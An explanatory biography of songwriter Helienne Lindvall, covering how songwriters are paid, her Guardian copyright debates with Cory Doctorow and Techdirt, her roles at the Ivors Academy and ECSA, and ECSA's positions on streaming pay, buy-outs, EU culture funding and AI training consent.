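# Helienne Lindvall: songwriter, music columnist and president of the European Composer and Songwriter Alliance

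## How did Helienne Lindvall make her career as a songwriter?

Helienne Lindvall is a Swedish songwriter based in London and a former Guardian columnist on the music business. Since 2022 she has been president of the European Composer and Songwriter Alliance (ECSA), a Brussels federation of national associations of composers and songwriters. ECSA re-elected her for another three years in 2025, according to CIAM's *ECSA elects new Board* (2025).

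Policymakers in Brussels listen to Lindvall's views on artificial intelligence mainly because she is president of the European Composer and Songwriter Alliance (ECSA). The European Union wrote its 2024 AI Act there, and companies train music generators on the kind of songs ECSA's members write. The alliance represents about 30,000 writers in 57 organisations. It wants the law to guarantee permission before anyone trains a model on a writer's work, fair pay for it, and openness about what the training data contains. These figures and demands come from *«Если вы не за столом, то вы в меню»* ("If you're not at the table, you're on the menu"), an October 2026 report by the Russian film site Фильм Про on a panel in Ghent where Lindvall spoke. She has also written songs for other people to sing since about 2000, and most of what she says about money in music is based on how that work pays.

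### How a songwriter who does not perform gets paid

A record contains two separate pieces of property. The song, meaning the melody and words, initially belongs to whoever wrote it. The recording usually belongs to a record label or the artist.

A song and its recording can have different owners, and investors trade them separately. In June 2026 Fortune (2026) reported that Max Martin and Shellback, the Swedish writers behind many of Taylor Swift's biggest singles, had sold their share of the songs "Style" and "...Ready for It?" to the investment firm HarbourView. Swift had recently bought back the recordings of her first six albums. The sale did not affect anything she owned, because Martin and Shellback sold only their own share of the songs.

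A songwriter who doesn't perform earns money only from the songs, and is due a royalty each time somebody sells, streams, broadcasts or publicly performs one. No individual could collect that money from every radio station, streaming service and bar, so writers join a collecting society, such as PRS for Music in Britain or STIM in Sweden, which licenses many writers' works together and shares out the proceeds. Most professionals also sign with a publisher, which pitches their songs to artists and producers, handles the registrations and paperwork, and keeps part of the income. The publisher often pays an advance too, which matters a good deal because writers normally receive no fee for a day spent writing in a studio. The publisher recovers the advance from the first royalties the songs earn, so a writer can have a record in the shops and receive nothing from it for some time.

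Concert fees and T-shirt sales go to the performer. The promoter pays a few per cent of ticket receipts to a collecting society for the songwriters, but their share is small next to what the headliner earns. Lindvall has given this difference in income as the reason writers and artists were slow to work together on streaming. In a late-2020 interview, Connects Music's *Helienne Lindvall*, she explained that artists had been able to cover their losses on recorded music by touring. When the pandemic stopped the tours, performers had to live on the same royalties as everyone else.

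### Stockholm, New York, London

Lindvall grew up in Stockholm and went to a performing arts high school there, where she studied singing, choir, composition and classical guitar alongside the ordinary subjects. At 17, she got her first professional work through a classmate who had sung in the Swedish heats for Eurovision and then made an album. Lindvall sang backing vocals on the album and on the summer tour that followed. She told Connects Music that the work paid far better than her catering job the summer before.

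She went on to work as a session singer, recording artist and performer in Stockholm and New York, then settled in London. ECSA's *Helienne Lindvall*, the alliance's profile of its president, gives this order, and other organisations repeat it in nearly the same words, which suggests that they all work from one supplied biography. None of them dates the New York years or names a record she made there. The closest thing to a starting date for her songwriting is in She Is The Music's *About Helienne Lindvall*, an entry in a directory of women in the industry, which lists her as a songwriter from 2000.

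Lindvall was making demos as an artist when one of them reached the managing director of Universal Music Publishing Scandinavia, who asked whether she would consider writing for other singers. By her account, the idea had hardly occurred to her. Universal put her in a studio with some of its writers, and she liked it. She soon had offers from the publishers Universal, BMG and Chrysalis, and chose BMG.

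Lindvall says that just after she signed the deal, BMG sent her to a songwriting camp outside Nashville, where the participants slept in cabins in a state park. Every morning the publisher announced who would write together in groups of three. Each group wrote a song in its cabin by lunch and performed it for the others, then new groups formed and wrote another before dinner. On the second night the writers passed round a guitar and sang their biggest hits. Manuel Seal played "You Make Me Wanna", which Usher had made famous, and Allan Rich played "Run to You", a Whitney Houston song from *The Bodyguard*. Lindvall had not known that they had written these songs. She says she decided that evening to make a living as a songwriter, and she liked that these people could walk down any street without being recognised.

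The deal also showed her a weakness of publishing contracts, which is that the company holding them can be sold. Universal agreed to buy BMG's publishing business from Bertelsmann in 2006 and completed the purchase in 2007, so Lindvall ended up at the publisher she had turned down. (Today's BMG is a newer company, which Bertelsmann started in 2008.) Short biographies tend to blur this. She Writes Songs' *Helienne Lindvall*, for instance, lists deals with both BMG and Universal, as if she had sought a second publisher. Her own account is more believable because it fits the known history of the companies. It also places the BMG signing, for which none of the profiles gives a year, before 2007.

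In sessions, she usually writes the topline, which is the melody and lyrics that go over a backing track. With a dance producer, she generally has a basic track to start from. With a singer, she begins by talking, to find out what is going on in the person's life and what the lyric might be about, and she brings titles and scraps of melody in case the conversation produces no ideas. She thinks people need to be relaxed enough to suggest something ridiculous, and likes to quote the country writer Bob DiPiero: "It's only a tiny difference between a stupid idea and $250,000."

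### The songs

Her best-documented credit is "Turn On the Music", a 2005 single by Roger Sanchez, the American house DJ whose "Another Chance" had reached number one in Britain four years earlier. 45worlds, a collectors' database, lists five versions of the track on the Dutch CD single of December 2005, with Sanchez and Lindvall as the composers of all five and GTO as the vocalist. The Swedish DJ Axwell made two of the versions and is credited as their producer but not as a composer. Because a remix is a new recording of an existing song, the songwriters earn from it no matter who made it.

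The Paris music convention MaMA calls the song a club hit, which seems about right. According to Official Charts' *TURN ON THE MUSIC*, in late summer 2005 it peaked at number 15 on both the British dance chart, where it spent two weeks, and the independent chart, where it spent four. It reached only number 197 on the main British singles chart. It did much better in Finland, where it reached number five, and it made the top 40 in the Netherlands and Flanders.

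The other names that recur in her biographies are harder to check. She has worked with the blues singer Big Daddy Wilson and with The Dark Tenor, who mixes classical singing with pop, but the biographies name no song for either. The Wilson connection dates back to at least 2014, when the Berlin conference re:publica mentioned it in its speaker notes. ECSA lists Jörgen Elofsson "(Kelly Clarkson, Britney Spears)" among her collaborators, meaning that Lindvall has written with Elofsson, and that he has written for Clarkson and Spears. The same applies to Patrik Berger and Robyn, and to Steve McEwan and Carrie Underwood.

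In 2016, Lindvall's song "A Better Man", written with Andrew Fromm and Peter Kvint, competed to become the United Kingdom's Eurovision entry. ECSA's profile says it made the "UK Eurovision finals", meaning the British selection show, not the Eurovision Song Contest itself. The BBC televised the show, *Eurovision: You Decide*, from the O2 Forum in London on 26 February, with six songs competing. The singer of "A Better Man" was Matthew James, whom BBC's *Listen to Matthew James's entry for Eurovision* (2016) introduced as a former boyband member with a ballad. Eurovision.tv explained before the show that the six songs came from public submissions, which a fan club helped to sift; a contest among members of the British songwriters' association BASCA; and a search through the music industry. Which of these routes "A Better Man" took is not on record.

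"A Better Man" lost to "You're Not Alone", sung by the duo Joe and Jake. An expert panel commented on the songs, but the public vote alone decided the winner. Eurovision.tv's *Joe & Jake to represent the United Kingdom in Stockholm* (2016) lists the six songs in order of appearance and names only the winner, so it is unclear where "A Better Man" placed among the other five. Joe and Jake finished 24th out of 26 in the Eurovision final in Stockholm, Lindvall's home city. Reaching the last six in what the organisers called one of the BBC's biggest song searches is still a decent result for a songwriter, though a smaller one than the wording implies.

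Her more recent work is mostly dance and electronic music. In 2020, when she could not travel, she wrote with people over Zoom and LANDR Sessions, software that sends studio sound between collaborators. She also wrote more on her own than she had for years. She told Connects Music that "Unwant You", with Glass Keys and Dani Senior, and "Deeper Love", for the label Ultra, were on the way. MaMA's list of her later releases includes "Unwant You", "Locked In Your Love" and "Let My Love Shine Through", the last with the singer Ada Vox (whose name ECSA misspells as "Ava"). Lindvall also told Connects Music that she was thinking about becoming an artist again and releasing her own music, but the later profiles mention no such record.

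Nearly all these biographies, from re:publica's in 2014 onwards, call her an "award-winning" songwriter, but none of them names the award, and no award could be found. She chaired the Ivor Novello Awards, the main British prizes for songwriting, which is different from winning one. The phrase is best left out of accounts of her career until somebody names the award.

### Fifty songs a year

By Lindvall's own reckoning, a club hit, a near miss on television and a string of smaller releases are roughly what a working songwriter should expect from more than twenty years of work. She estimates that a writer finishes about 50 songs a year, that a handful of those come out, and that one or two earn money. Her figures are one professional's estimate, not survey data, and writers with a run of hits behind them will do better.

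Taken at face value, these numbers mean that one or two songs, 2% to 4% of the year's work, earn all the money. If a handful means five, nine songs in ten never reach the public. At the Nashville camp's pace of two songs a day, a writer could finish all fifty in 25 days. Writing more songs is evidently easier than finding an artist to record them and a label to release them, and the writer controls neither. The one or two songs that earn money also have several owners. "A Better Man" had three writers, and an equal split (the actual one is not public) would give each of them a third, before any publisher took its share.

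Even a song on a successful album may earn its writer little. In 2022 Lindvall told Synchtank, a music-rights software company that also reports on the industry, about a songwriter she knew who had a song on a gold-selling album and asked the label for a gold disc to hang in her studio. The label wanted £200 for it, which was more than the song had earned her.

The story is second-hand and leaves out the country, the writer's share of the song, and whether an advance was still being paid off. A rough calculation shows why it is still striking. British labels have traditionally paid 8.5% of a CD's dealer price for the use of the songs, spread across the tracks. If an album has twelve songs of equal length and a dealer price of £8, each song earns a little under 6p a copy, or about £5,700 at 100,000 copies, the British threshold for a gold album. A writer with half the song would get about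 £2,800 before the publisher's cut. The amount is the same whether her song is the hit single or the track that everybody skips, because the buyer has paid for the whole disc.

On a streaming service, each track earns according to how often people play it. Streams now count towards gold discs too, so a few popular songs can take an album a long way towards one while the other tracks earn almost nothing. The writer of a lesser-known album track used to get a modest cheque because somebody else's hit sold the album. Those cheques were a fair part of the income of a songwriter who placed a handful of songs a year and didn't tour.

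## What did she argue in her Guardian columns?

Lindvall started writing about music for the Guardian in 2007, while also working as a songwriter. Her weekly column, "Behind the Music", covered subjects from how people write songs to copyright law and ran until August 2012. That September she started a second column, "Plugged In", on the paper's media site. These dates come from re:publica's 2014 speaker notes, which don't include an end date for "Plugged In". Connects Music dates both columns from 2008, which is too early for "Plugged In", but "Behind the Music" may well have begun that year, after her first articles.

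She also wrote for The Australian, the trade site Digital Music News, the website Netopia and STIM's magazine. In August 2012 she published a chapter in the Swedish book *Myten om Internet* ("The Myth of the Internet"). Her most debated columns were about who gets paid when listeners can get music free or nearly free.

### A $25,000 speaker

When Lindvall published "The cost of free" in late September 2010, record sales had been falling for about a decade, and a number of writers and technologists were advising artists to treat free copies as advertising and earn their money some other way. Lindvall pointed out that several of these people charged a lot to speak at conferences. She reported that a booking agent had quoted a conference organiser $25,000 for Cory Doctorow, a science-fiction novelist who gives his books away online and who also wrote a column for the Guardian. She also named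 Peter Sunde, a founder of The Pirate Bay, a Swedish site people used to find and download copied music and films, and put his fee at up to £5,000.

Techdirt, a technology blog critical of copyright enforcement, responded almost at once. In *Once More, With Feeling*, it argued that nobody had said everything should be free. The advice was to give away what costs nothing to copy and charge for what is scarce, such as a person's time. By that reasoning, charging a speaking fee follows the advice and isn't hypocritical. Techdirt also noted that the Guardian was giving her column away.

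That refutes the hypocrisy charge, at least against Doctorow. Lindvall was also wrong to group him with Sunde. Doctorow gave away his own books, while The Pirate Bay helped people take other people's work without permission, which a songwriter has far more reason to object to.

Doctorow also disputed what she wrote about his speaking fees, first in the comments under her article and then on 5 October in his column "The real cost of free". In a summary on his website, he wrote that most of his talks were free, a few were paid, and only a "tiny fraction" of the paid ones brought in large amounts. He asked for the high fee to discourage people from booking him.

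*if free culture is going to be so great, why are bullies...* (2011), a blog post by the Canadian writer John Degen, gives some support to Lindvall's figure. By Degen's account, Doctorow first made forceful denials, then admitted that his fee for professional bookings was close to what she had reported. Degen is hardly neutral, since he shared Lindvall's side of the copyright argument and had fallen out with Doctorow. But the admission fits Doctorow's own explanation that the fee was a deterrent, because a fee can only deter people if an agent actually quotes it. The $25,000 was evidently a real asking price, and Techdirt's *Cory Doctorow Explains Why 'Free' Isn't His Concern* (2010) went too far in calling her claims about his fees "flat-out wrong". Lindvall was wrong, however, to present the fee as his living, since he gave most of his talks for free.

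### What Doctorow was worried about

After addressing the fees, Doctorow replied that he had never told artists in general to give their work away. It had worked for him, and others could try it or not. Futurismic's *Cory Doctorow lays down his not-actually-a-manifesto* quotes him as saying he is "not really bothered" what other artists do, because almost all of them will fail to make a living whichever method they choose. It had taken him 19 years to give up his day job. He cited a claim by Alanis Morissette's lawyer that 97% of artists signed to major labels before Napster, the file-sharing service launched in 1999, had earned $600 a year or less from their deals. That figure is a second-hand report of a lawyer's remark at a conference and should carry little weight. The general point that few artists make a living is hard to dispute, though, and Lindvall herself estimated that only one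 or two songs in fifty earn anything.

Lindvall and Doctorow disagreed about who was misleading artists. Lindvall thought it was people who made a success of giving work away and talked as though others could do the same. Hypebot's *Most Ways That Artists Try To Earn Money Will Fail* (2010) quotes Doctorow as blaming the labels, film studios and sellers of copy-protection software for implying that artists would all be earning a living if it weren't for pirates.

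He did care about how these companies tried to stop copying. He objected to digital rights management, the software locks that prevent people from copying or altering things they have bought, and to any plan that required websites to censor users' posts or internet providers to monitor their customers. The American record industry had already sued 40,000 people. France had begun sending out 10,000 warnings a week under a law that allowed a household's internet connection to be cut off after three accusations of copying. Doctorow expected the same in Britain soon under the Digital Economy Act, which Parliament had hurried through that spring.

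He was right to take the danger seriously, but his forecast was wrong. Britain never brought disconnection into force, and France abolished it as a penalty in 2013. A songwriter could also agree with everything he wrote about surveillance and still not know how she would earn a living.

### What a songwriter has to sell

Lindvall's second column, in November 2010, was better. She accepted that lecturing might support some authors who gave away their books, but argued that music was different. Making a record usually takes a team, including producers, engineers and songwriters who are not part of the act. These people don't sell T-shirts or tour, and nobody would pay them to appear in person.

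Techdirt's *Embracing New Opportunities Is Being Defeatist?* replied that books also take a team, including editors, agents and publishers, and that people in every industry like to think theirs is the exception. It added that most of the people Lindvall was worried about earned a flat fee rather than a share of record sales, so free copies would cost them nothing as long as the artist could still afford to hire them.

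The comparison with books is fair, and she had no good reason to belittle editors' work. The flat-fee argument is largely true of studio engineers, but it is wrong about songwriters, who normally live on royalties and, unlike the rest of the team, get no fee for the session. Techdirt's general advice to give away copies and charge for your time therefore works poorly for them. Songwriters could try to change the custom by asking for a fee, but in 2010 an artist who gave away a recording was also giving away the songwriter's main source of income.

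She added that many writers and producers she knew had been excited to get a song recorded, only to see the artist or label release it as a free download. The download might promote the singer, but it did nothing for the writers, because downloads carried no credits. Futurismic's *My rejoinder to another rejoinder to Doctorow's rejoinder*, an almost line-by-line reply to her column, blamed the label for leaving out the credits and the writer for signing a contract that allowed the giveaway. It is right about the credits, which were missing from paid downloads too and could be added. But it misunderstands the contracts. Songwriters who aren't in the band sign with a publisher, and they have no contract with the artist and label, who usually decide whether to give the record away.

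Lindvall was less convincing when she defended the industry. To people who thought record labels deserved to go under for how they had treated artists, she replied that two wrongs don't make a right, and cited her own experience with BMG. She had signed with the publisher "almost 10 years ago", which would put the deal at around 2001. The deal had let her write full time when she was unproven, and BMG had since agreed to give back songs that nobody had recorded, though the contract did not oblige it to. Futurismic said such generosity was very rare and pointed to the producer Steve Albini, who had worked out how a band could sell many records for a major label and still owe it money. A simpler objection is that BMG was her music publisher, so her good luck there is little evidence of how record labels treat artists.

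Lindvall also criticised the websites where people shared their work. Many creators were using Creative Commons licences, standard terms by which an author allows others to copy a work, sometimes only for non-commercial purposes. Lindvall asked what "non-commercial" could mean when YouTube had sold for $1.65 billion and Flickr, a photo-sharing site, for $35 million. She argued that the platforms made money from freely shared work while its creators did not.

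Techdirt replied that creators got a good deal, because YouTube provided for free the software, servers and bandwidth that people once had to arrange themselves to put a video online. Futurismic added that record company shareholders had always profited from musicians too, and that nobody was forced to use a particular site. Both points are sound, mainly for people who choose to upload their own work. They don't help a songwriter whose song somebody else has uploaded, since she gets no say and the free hosting goes to the uploader. In 2019 the European Union moved towards Lindvall's position with a Copyright Directive that makes large platforms seek licences for the music their users post. Under the directive, platforms are also supposed to keep out unlicensed work, which in practice means automatic filters, so Doctorow's fear about censoring what users post was reasonable too.

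Her opening argument was weaker than any of these. Copying might be easy, she wrote, but so is posting anonymous death threats, and that doesn't make it right. Futurismic found the comparison out of all proportion. It also didn't answer Doctorow's argument that copying could not be stopped without harmful measures, which doesn't depend on whether copying is right. The example probably came from experience. In a 2011 column for The Australian, quoted by Degen, Lindvall said she had received death threats on Twitter for her opinions and had thought about never speaking out again. Attackers had disabled the website of an independent label that defended her.

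Despite their dispute, Lindvall and Doctorow proposed similar remedies. Lindvall wanted internet providers to include an unlimited music service in the price of a broadband subscription. Doctorow favoured a blanket licence, under which providers' customers would pay a regular fee to download and share music from any source, and rightsholders would be paid according to what people played. Both plans would raise money without anyone having to watch or sue listeners. Futurismic had some sympathy with the idea, but wondered why a profitable internet provider should be any better as a middleman than YouTube.

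### Spotify and the independents

By then Spotify, which had opened to the public in 2008, was giving listeners something close to what Lindvall had asked for. In February 2011 she questioned in her column whether it treated all labels alike. She reported that the major record companies owned part of Spotify and had better terms than the independent labels.

Her column was one of several reports, drawing on the Swedish press, that artists on major labels were paid considerably more than artists on independent ones. The highest figure reported was six times as much. In Hartley's TechRadar article, *Spotify denies reports of paltry payments to indies*, Spotify's spokesman called this "utterly false" and said the Guardian had relied on old and speculative stories. Hartley could not determine who was right because Spotify's contracts with labels were secret.

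The shareholdings are public record. In 2009, The Local's *Music biz snapped up Spotify shares* described a Luxembourg filing showing that record companies had bought 18% of Spotify in October 2008 for about 100,000 kronor, or $14,000. In 2018, Music Business Worldwide's *Here's exactly how many shares the major labels and Merlin bought* used the filings to give the exact price, €8,804.40 for 352,176 shares, or 2.5 cents each. Sony BMG got 6% of the company, Universal 5%, Warner 4% and EMI 2%. The remaining 1% went to Merlin, an agency that negotiates for some of the larger independent labels, so at least some independents had a stake too. The majors therefore held 17%, slightly less than the 18% that Tribune's *Laissez Faire Listening* (2025) gives them.

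Lindvall was right about the shares, and the claim about better terms is very plausible. Tribune writes that Spotify could not have survived without the majors' consent, and that the majors used this leverage to get equity, advances and free advertising. Small labels outside Merlin have had to accept more or less what the platform offered.

Advances could explain the sixfold gap. Spotify divides its royalties pro rata, so a label with 5% of the plays gets about 5% of the money, and a play of a Lady Gaga song should earn roughly what any other play earns. But if a label receives a £100,000 advance, its plays earn only £20,000, and it doesn't have to return the rest, it has in effect been paid five times the normal rate. Such large differences were possible when few people were paying for streaming, but nobody outside the companies, including a columnist working from press reports, could have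 shown that they existed.

The shares became far more valuable after 2011. Warner had paid a little under €2,000 for its 4%, at two and a half cents a share. In 2018, after Spotify's stock-market listing, Warner sold about three quarters of its holding for some $400 million. Sony, which had bought more shares along the way, sold half of its holding for around $750 million. Because a gain on shares is not a royalty, a company owes its artists part of it only if it has agreed to share. Music Business Worldwide quotes Sony's promise to share part of its net gain with its artists and the labels it distributes, but the promise does not include songwriters.

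Lindvall and her old critics had ended up closer together on streaming royalties. Techdirt's *Swedish Artists Looking To Take Labels To Court Over Spotify Royalties* defended Spotify by arguing that it paid out over 70% of its revenue and that the labels kept most of that money. It cited an estimate that artists received only 6% to 10% of what their labels collected. In her late-2020 interview, Lindvall said that streaming had "largely benefitted the bigger labels" while those who created the music were left behind, and she called for the whole system to change.

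### Plastic pop

In June 2012, a couple of months before "Behind the Music" ended, she asked whether piracy was making pop music worse. She argued that labels with less money take fewer risks and put what they have into ready-made stars, so a new Nirvana never gets its chance. She called the result a "self-perpetuating conveyer belt of cookie-cutter pop stars". Two rock musicians supported her. Noel Gallagher of Oasis said, in strong language, that his record had cost a quarter of a million pounds to make and that he wanted the money back. Billy Corgan of the Smashing Pumpkins complained of having to beg people to spend $10.

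Techdirt's *The New Elitism* (2012) easily showed that piracy did not create manufactured pop. Radio stations were playing the same few hits repeatedly in the 1950s, and companies were assembling bands to order in the 1960s, long before anyone could download a song. (Techdirt also cited the Eurovision Song Contest, which it dated to 1952, four years too early.) Piracy could still have made labels more cautious. Testing that would require comparing how many unknown acts they signed before and after file sharing, and how long they kept them. Neither Lindvall's quoted argument nor Techdirt's reply contains any such numbers, and the experience of two established rock stars is weak evidence of what happens to beginners.

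Techdirt cited artists such as Amanda Palmer and the band OK Go, who had left their labels and done very well. But both had found much of their audience while a record company was paying for recording and promotion, the kind of investment Lindvall was afraid of losing. Doctorow had allowed for this in 2010, when he wrote that giving work away could help an artist, especially one who already had "a label or a publisher, to get people to care".

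## How did she come to lead Europe's composers and songwriters?

Lindvall came to ECSA through BASCA, the British songwriters' association, whose members first elected her to a committee in 2015. Over the next few years she also worked for three music-technology companies. The first was trying to fix a problem she had complained about as a columnist, that songwriters' names tend to get lost before a recording reaches listeners.

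### Three writers and 125 per cent

From about 2016 Lindvall was head of business and songwriter relations at Auddly, a Swedish start-up later renamed Session. Its founders included Max Martin and Björn Ulvaeus of ABBA. According to the Audio Engineering Society (AES, 2019), she had just left Auddly after three years when she spoke at the society's Dublin convention that March.

Auddly was meant for situations like this invented one. A singer, a topline writer and a producer write a song in an afternoon and go home without discussing who owns how much of it. The singer registers 40% with her collecting society, the topline writer 50% and the producer 35%, which adds up to 125%. The society can't tell which claims are too high, so it usually holds the money back until they agree. That can be difficult, because they may remember the afternoon differently by then, and each may have a publisher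 who wants a bigger share.

In its description on Brainville, Auddly listed "song split disputes" among the industry's biggest challenges. Its app let writers record their shares while still in the studio. Irish Tech News' *IMRO Partner with Swedish Tech Start-up Auddly* describes a partnership with the Irish collecting society IMRO that also let writers confirm their membership and the international number that identifies them. Names alone don't reliably identify writers, since two writers can share a name and one writer can use several.

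Performers have a separate set of numbers. PPL, which collects royalties for performers and record companies in Britain, worked with Auddly and a Swedish society, SAMI, so that a label could receive a musician's number with the recording. The label could then register who had played on it, and the societies would know whom to pay.

The app would record whatever split the writers agreed on, even an unfair one. A beginner writing with a star, for example, may accept 10% of a song after writing half of it. Still, the day of the session is a good time to agree on the split, because everyone remembers who did what and there is no money to fight over yet.

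Lindvall became director of industry relations for Europe at VEVA Sound, which archives recordings and collects credits for record labels. Her Dublin panel was about metadata, the information attached to a recording, such as its writers' names. She spoke on the same subject at an EU conference on the data economy in 2019, according to She Is The Music.

Her next job was director of business development and artist relations at the British arm of LANDR. The company is best known for software that automates mastering, the final adjustment of a recording's sound before release. Queen Mary University of London says more than 9.5 million tracks have been mastered with it. Lindvall had taken the job by about the end of 2020, but it's unclear from the profiles when she left. In late 2020 she told Connects Music that one of the company's products, LANDR Sessions, sounded much better than Zoom. LANDR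 employed her at around that time, but the interview doesn't mention the connection.

### The Ivors Academy

BASCA had separate committees for classical, jazz, media and songwriting members. PRS for Music's *BASCA announces Executive Committee election results* (2015) lists Lindvall among the 12 people elected to the songwriting committee, along with Ray Davies of the Kinks and Barry Mason, who co-wrote "Delilah". Crispin Hunt, who was also elected, later chaired the association's board.

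She had joined that board by the next elections, when she kept her seat. PRS for Music's *BASCA scholarship recipient revealed*, which reports the results, is undated. But Hunt mentions the "ongoing issues surrounding Article 13", the draft number of the EU's platform-licensing rule, so the elections were probably in 2018.

By March 2019, when BASCA was about to become the Ivors Academy, Lindvall chaired its songwriter committee and the Ivor Novello Awards. She also sat on the academy's board, which Hunt chaired. She Is The Music calls her "Chair & Board Director" of the academy, which wrongly suggests that she led it.

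She used the committee post partly to change who sat on it. She told Connects Music that she had approached songwriters outside the usual circle, and that Hannah V, Tre Jean Marie, Kojo Samuel and Cass the Beatmaker had joined the committee as a result. Janée "Jin Jin" Bennett had joined the board. Her main task at the awards in 2020 was keeping the ceremony going despite the pandemic. The organisers postponed it, then turned it into a broadcast on Apple Music and left the lifetime awards for the following year. Lindvall was also a trustee of the Ivors Academy Trust, the academy's charity, but her profiles don't give dates for that role or describe her work in it.

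Her most political work was in the academy's policy unit, which prepares its campaigns. The academy and the Musicians' Union launched #FixStreaming in 2020 and asked for a public inquiry into how streaming services pay. A committee of MPs agreed to hold one. At the end of that year, Lindvall narrated *New Song*, a BBC programme about how streaming had affected songwriting.

In July 2021, the MPs called for a "complete reset" of streaming. Their main proposal on pay was to give performers a share of streaming income that they could not sign away to a label. This would have helped the singers and session players who had campaigned with songwriters while concert halls were shut, but it did not address the songwriters' complaint that the streaming royalties they already received were too small.

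### How nine people choose a president

ECSA began with a congress in Vienna in 2006, where more than 30 composers' associations signed a letter of intent to form a federation. They founded it on 7 March 2007 at the Teatro Circo Price in Madrid. ECSA describes the federation as an alliance of three existing ones: APCOE for popular music, ECF for contemporary and classical music, and FFACE for film and television music. The founders wanted one body to represent writers of every kind of music to the EU.

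The three federations are now ECSA's committees. Each elects a chair and two vice-chairs, and these nine people form the board. The board chooses a president, two vice-presidents and a treasurer from among its members. A songwriter in Oslo therefore has only an indirect say in who becomes president. She belongs to a Norwegian association, which takes part in a committee that elects three of the nine board members. At BASCA, members had voted for their committees directly.

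Lindvall became president of ECSA on 14 February 2022, at an online meeting. She succeeded Alfons Karabuda, a Swedish composer who had led ECSA for 15 years, nearly its whole existence. At the time, she was only a vice-chair of the popular-music committee, under the Norwegian Ole Henrik Antonsen (ECSA, 2022). The board re-elected her as president in Brussels in March 2025, for a term that runs to 2028, and she also became the committee's chair.

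Zahra Mani of the contemporary and classical committee and Jesper Hansen of the film and television committee have been the vice-presidents both times. Each branch of music therefore has one of the top three posts. Neither election announcement gives the number of votes or names a defeated candidate, so it is hard to tell whether anyone stood against Lindvall.

Between the two elections, she changed the association she represents. In 2022 she represented the Ivors Academy on the board, but by 2025, according to CIAM, she represented its Swedish counterpart, SKAP, where she is also a director. Neither announcement gives a reason for the switch. As a result, the leader of ECSA's EU lobbying now represents an association from a member state, which Britain no longer is.

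### Eight per cent, or one payment

Lindvall has continued to campaign on streaming at ECSA. As its president, she told the culture website Creatives Unite in August 2025 that the streaming system was "increasingly unsustainable" for composers and songwriters. She cited a study by CISAC, the global federation of collecting societies, that put composers' and songwriters' share of streaming revenue at 8%.

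For songwriters to earn more from streaming, listeners would have to pay more, streaming services keep less, or the owners of recordings accept a smaller share. Record labels take the most, so they are the obvious source, but performers also want more of the labels' money. Lindvall usually argues for reform on grounds of variety as well as fairness. She told Connects Music that without it there would be a "winner-takes-all music scene". In January 2024 the European Parliament passed a non-binding resolution calling for fairer pay for authors from streaming.

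Buy-out contracts pay a composer once, with no later royalties however successful the programme is. They mainly affect film and television composers, so on this issue Lindvall speaks for people whose work differs from her own. ECSA was campaigning against buy-outs before she became president. In a survey of its members reported by ECSA (2021), 53% had come across such contracts, 63% said they had become more common over three years, and 66% had been made to give up some of their rights. The last two figures presumably refer only to members who had come across a buy-out, since both are higher than 53%. People who have had a bad contract are also more likely to answer a survey about bad contracts, so the figures are better evidence that buy-outs are common than of exactly how common they are.

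Most programmes earn little after their first showing, so a composer who takes a lump sum of €10,000 for a series that flops may do better than one who waited for royalties. But composers traditionally get both a fee for writing the music and royalties afterwards. If a company pays only the usual fee and keeps the royalties, the composer does as much work but cannot earn more from a hit. The EU's 2019 Copyright Directive partly supports ECSA's view. It entitles authors to "appropriate and proportionate" pay, and its preamble allows lump sums, but not as the rule. However, many buy-outs, particularly for the global video services, are written under the law of a country outside the EU.

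Lindvall also objects to "pseudo-publishing", in which a broadcaster or producer makes the composer give the publisher's share of the royalties to a company it controls. That company does little or none of a publisher's work. Her own BMG deal had at least paid for the time she spent learning to write.

### A misprinted budget

Lindvall hoped EU subsidies could help end such contracts. In July 2025 the European Commission proposed AgoraEU, a programme for 2028 to 2034 that would merge Creative Europe, the EU's fund for culture and film, with a fund for citizens' rights and equality. She welcomed the proposal's passage on artists' working conditions as a step towards "conditionality", which would require organisations to treat artists fairly to get public money.

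The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) gives her less than that. It provides that the culture strand shall "contribute to the improvement of working conditions for artists", but it does not make grants depend on the contracts recipients offer, and it does not mention buy-outs. Most of the composers concerned work in film and television, which come under a separate strand, Media+, and the article on audiovisual funding has no equivalent sentence on working conditions.

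The interview gives culture's part of the budget as "approximately €1.796 million", which is a thousand times too small. It also gives culture's share as 21%, and 21% of the €8.582 billion the Commission proposed for the whole programme is about €1.8 billion. Cineuropa, a film news site, gives the correct figure of €1.796 billion, up 123% from €805.9 million. The mistake probably comes from punctuation, since much of continental Europe writes 1,796 million as "1.796 million".

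The new sum averages about €257 million a year over seven years for theatre, books, museums, heritage and music across the EU. The figures are not adjusted for inflation, but if prices rose by 2% a year between the two budgets, culture would still get nearly twice as much as before. Lindvall called this "only the minimum necessary" but did not say how much would be enough.

She also faulted the proposal for having no measures specific to music and no successor to Music Moves Europe, an earlier EU initiative for the sector. She wants an EU strategy for music and a European Music Observatory to collect figures on the business. Film already has a similar body, the European Audiovisual Observatory, and the proposal sets aside money for the EU's membership fee there. Its closest provision for music is a general promise of better data on culture.

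Creative Europe co-finances ECSA, so ECSA has its own interest in this budget. Lindvall told Creatives Unite that she was glad the proposal kept its support for networks of cultural organisations, and ECSA is such a network. The interview contains no mention of the grant. The grant is a reason to give her praise for that part of the programme less weight, although the EU commonly funds groups that lobby it, and scattered professions such as songwriting would find it harder to be heard in Brussels without the money. It affects her case for an observatory less, because better figures would be useful to songwriters whoever collected them.

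National governments have shown little interest in a separate budget for music. Culture Action Europe, a network that campaigns for cultural funding, found their early position "surprisingly silent" on the lack of dedicated money for fields such as music and books. The governments later agreed on a negotiating position that left the programme's size to the wider EU budget deal, according to The Brussels Times' *EU agrees stance on culture funding but sidesteps financial questions*. In Parliament, Emma Rafowicz, a French Socialist, and Alice Kuhnke, a Swedish Green, presented a draft report on 18 May 2026. They want the law to specify how the programme's money is divided, Agence Europe's *AgoraEU* reported. That would at least give ECSA a place in the law to seek a share for music.

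## How did she come to AI policy, and what does she ask for?

When Lindvall became president of ECSA in February 2022, no popular program could yet turn a typed description into a finished song. That year, ECSA set up a working group on technology and AI to look for new services that might affect writers' pay, according to ECSA's *Artificial Intelligence*. The EU was already negotiating the AI Act, based on a 2021 Commission draft written mainly with other uses of AI in mind.

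ECSA first took a public position on the Act on 9 February 2023, with five other federations of writers, directors, actors and musicians. The European Writers' Council's *Joint statement from authors’ and performers’ organisations on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) dealt mostly with labelling. National governments wanted to exempt "evidently creative" works from a duty to disclose that AI had made or altered them, and the six federations objected. The federations also wanted companies to get authors' consent before training on their work, but mentioned pay only in passing.

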